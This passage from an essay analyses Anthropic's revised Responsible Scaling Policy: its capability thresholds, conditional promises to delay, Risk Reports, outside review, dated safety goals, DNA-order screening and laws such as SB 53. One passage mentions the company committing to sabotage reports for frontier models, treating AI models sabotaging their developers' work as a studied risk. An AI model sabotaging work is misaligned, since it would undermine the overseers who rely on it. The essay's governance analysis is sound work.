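| Ability that a model reaches | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation to the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significant help with known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
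| Replacing the scarce experts needed for new weapons | Extend those protections to more kinds of use, and advise policymakers on the most worrying threats | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security strong enough to stop states stealing the weights |
| Automating AI research | Ambitious security research, full records of internal AI development, and Risk Reports reviewed by outsiders | The same argument for teams backed by leading states, and for the company's own staff up to the chief executive |

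Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report explaining how dangerous it thinks its models are and why it believes the benefits justify the risk. The reports also cover some models that only Anthropic's staff use.

The company still promises to delay in two situations. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong argument for safety, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are as good as theirs.

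That leaves out the case Anthropic fears most, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. A clear lead is probably rare. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

The policy also defines a "highly capable" model as one that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research. A model that could replace the world's leading weapons experts, but could not automate AI research, would trigger neither promise. For catastrophic misuse, the policy therefore now contains promises about safeguards but no firm promise to delay. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other circumstances too.

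### Does a promise bind if its author can revise it?

Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic by then, led the rewrite. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he points out that the company could always revise its policy, and had always said it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that the company was responsible for this.

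The exception was in a footnote, and in 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a bad actor racing recklessly towards an imminent global catastrophe. The second version of the policy widened it to cover any competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. An earlier forum post, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, called the company's presentation misleading because the policy did not strictly require a pause.

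Williams and Freund show why the rewrite matters even if the old pledge was always conditional. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and had to justify weakening them in response to competitors. Under the new one, it starts from weaker safeguards and strengthens them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. When nobody is sure what competitors are doing, which is common, the default has therefore shifted from caution to carrying on.

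Williams and Freund nevertheless came to view the change more favourably. If Anthropic had kept the pledge, it would have had to either fall behind or use the exception. Using the exception would have tempted the company to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. The old policy also gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since the admission could trigger a pause. A company that can acknowledge danger without having to stop may describe the danger more honestly. Williams and Freund still worry that other developers will copy the weaker promises without the reports, and they expect a report that admits unacceptable risk to cause far less alarm than a halted release.

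On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks that the new policy had not required. It also transferred more than 100 additional employees to safety work. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, it also paused the general release of new frontier models, less than two weeks after its shares began trading. Amodei said that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision.

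This is good evidence that a company can slow down without a binding promise, even under commercial pressure, but not that it will do so whenever a model becomes dangerous. Management decides when a voluntary delay begins and ends, whereas an if-then commitment lets outsiders ask whether its condition has been met.

The critics are therefore right that a promise its author can rewrite gives outsiders little assurance in the case they care about, when keeping it would be very expensive. Such a promise can still help inside a company by giving safety staff a deadline and a claim on resources. In the earlier example, this would shorten the time needed to prepare safeguards but would do little to raise k when the safeguard is a long pause.

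### Written arguments in place of fixed tests

Anthropic no longer lists the exact controls that future models will need. Instead, it asks for a "strong argument" that the risk is contained and lets the developer choose the evidence. This approach follows the idea behind Google's safety cases.

Requiring a safety argument works better for an unknown hazard than setting a fixed test. A developer can commit today to showing why a well-funded group could not use its model to make a new weapon, without knowing which questions will be hard for models in 2028 or which safeguards will exist. If a test becomes too easy, the developer must still show this and has to find better evidence.

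The same flexibility makes the standard hard to enforce, because people can disagree about whether an argument is strong far more easily than about whether a score is above 80%. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment. It would prefer that third parties decide which developers must make these arguments and which arguments are adequate.

The policy takes only a small step in that direction. Anthropic must obtain an outside review when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and omits information that a safety researcher would need to judge its conclusions. An independent trust that helps oversee the company can request a review at other times. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they may publish their disagreements, but they cannot stop a release.

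### Acting before the condition is met

A developer can avoid some arguments about thresholds by applying safeguards early. Anthropic and OpenAI did this with biology in 2025, though neither had shown that its model was dangerous. Anthropic later took a similar approach to sabotage when it launched Claude Opus 4.5, committing to write a sabotage report for every future frontier model that was clearly more capable. It could then do the analysis without first settling whether each model had crossed the threshold.

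This works for measures that aren't too burdensome, as Karnofsky's second criterion implies. It can't work for security that no company yet knows how to build, or for a year-long pause, which would be too burdensome to impose on every model that might conceivably be dangerous.

For expensive safeguards, a developer can instead set dates for the preparatory work. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap publicly lists such goals, which the company calls ambitious but not binding. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding weaknesses in its weapons classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report them. It wanted this ability in case it later faced attackers more sophisticated than those it could imitate. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that an automated system met the goal on October 6, almost three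 months early.

A dated goal avoids one weakness of the if-then form because it doesn't depend on recognising the hazard when it arrives. But Anthropic both chose the goal and judged whether it had met it. It can also change its list of goals, although it says it will try not to lower one just because it has missed it. The next deadlines are close. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company intends to publish a framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, or explain why it has not.

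### Protection outside the model

Society can also make an attack harder whichever model the attacker uses. Companies that sell synthetic DNA, for example, can check their customers and screen orders for dangerous sequences. Better disease surveillance could shorten an outbreak, and faster software repairs leave hackers fewer flaws to exploit.

Safeguards outside the model, such as suppliers screening orders, require much less foresight about AI than a developer's filter does. The filter has to recognise the dangerous request, but a supplier doesn't have to know whether the customer learned from a chatbot, a textbook or a colleague. These safeguards also reduce the collective-action problem, since they work against people who use a careless company's model or one they have downloaded.

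Suppose a model's safeguards stop 90% of attackers and screening independently stops 70%. With both in place, 3% get through instead of 10%. If attackers use a model without safeguards, screening still cuts the share who get through from 100% to 30%. The experts surveyed in 2025 expected that combining mandatory screening with stronger model safeguards would greatly reduce biological risk.

Outside protections also have gaps. Screening doesn't stop cyberattacks, or an attacker who already has the material or finds a supplier that doesn't check. Most of these measures also need governments or whole industries to act, which takes time. Anthropic's plan for models that could help create new weapons includes identifying the most worrying routes to an attack and advising policymakers on how to detect and respond to them. If that work begins only when a model reaches the threshold, the advice may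 come too late for anyone to build the defences.

### What the law requires

Planning for catastrophic risk is no longer entirely voluntary. Anthropic says that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the codes of practice under the European Union's AI Act have begun to require leading developers to create and publish frameworks for assessing and managing this risk. Company policies, including Anthropic's, helped shape these rules. According to Williams and Freund, SB 53 also requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk, and under the EU code, developers are expected to produce safety and security reports.

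These duties make it harder for a company to abandon planning altogether. But the developer still writes the framework that the law requires, and it may differ from the company's own policy. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal obligations, partly because SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" specifically, while the company's own policy uses the term more loosely. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi relays a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that the legal document is weaker and contains nothing binding about models in internal use. If Calvin is right, the legal framework has no binding commitments covering internal use, where some of the most serious incidents of 2026 began.

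In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes that the law go further and cover risk assessment, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside companies, limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and the overall pace of development. As Mathur describes the plan, companies would have to assess the risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the model, and regulators could block its training, internal use or release.

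Such a law would address the collective-action argument because it would also bind competitors, and a company could not rewrite it as a threshold approached. It would still be uncertain what to test. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supports compulsory risk reports but doubts that anyone can specify one that an unwilling company could not manipulate, and asks who would decide whether a report was good enough. Regulators would have to make that decision before training began, when they would have no finished model to test and would have to rely on forecasts and results from its predecessors.
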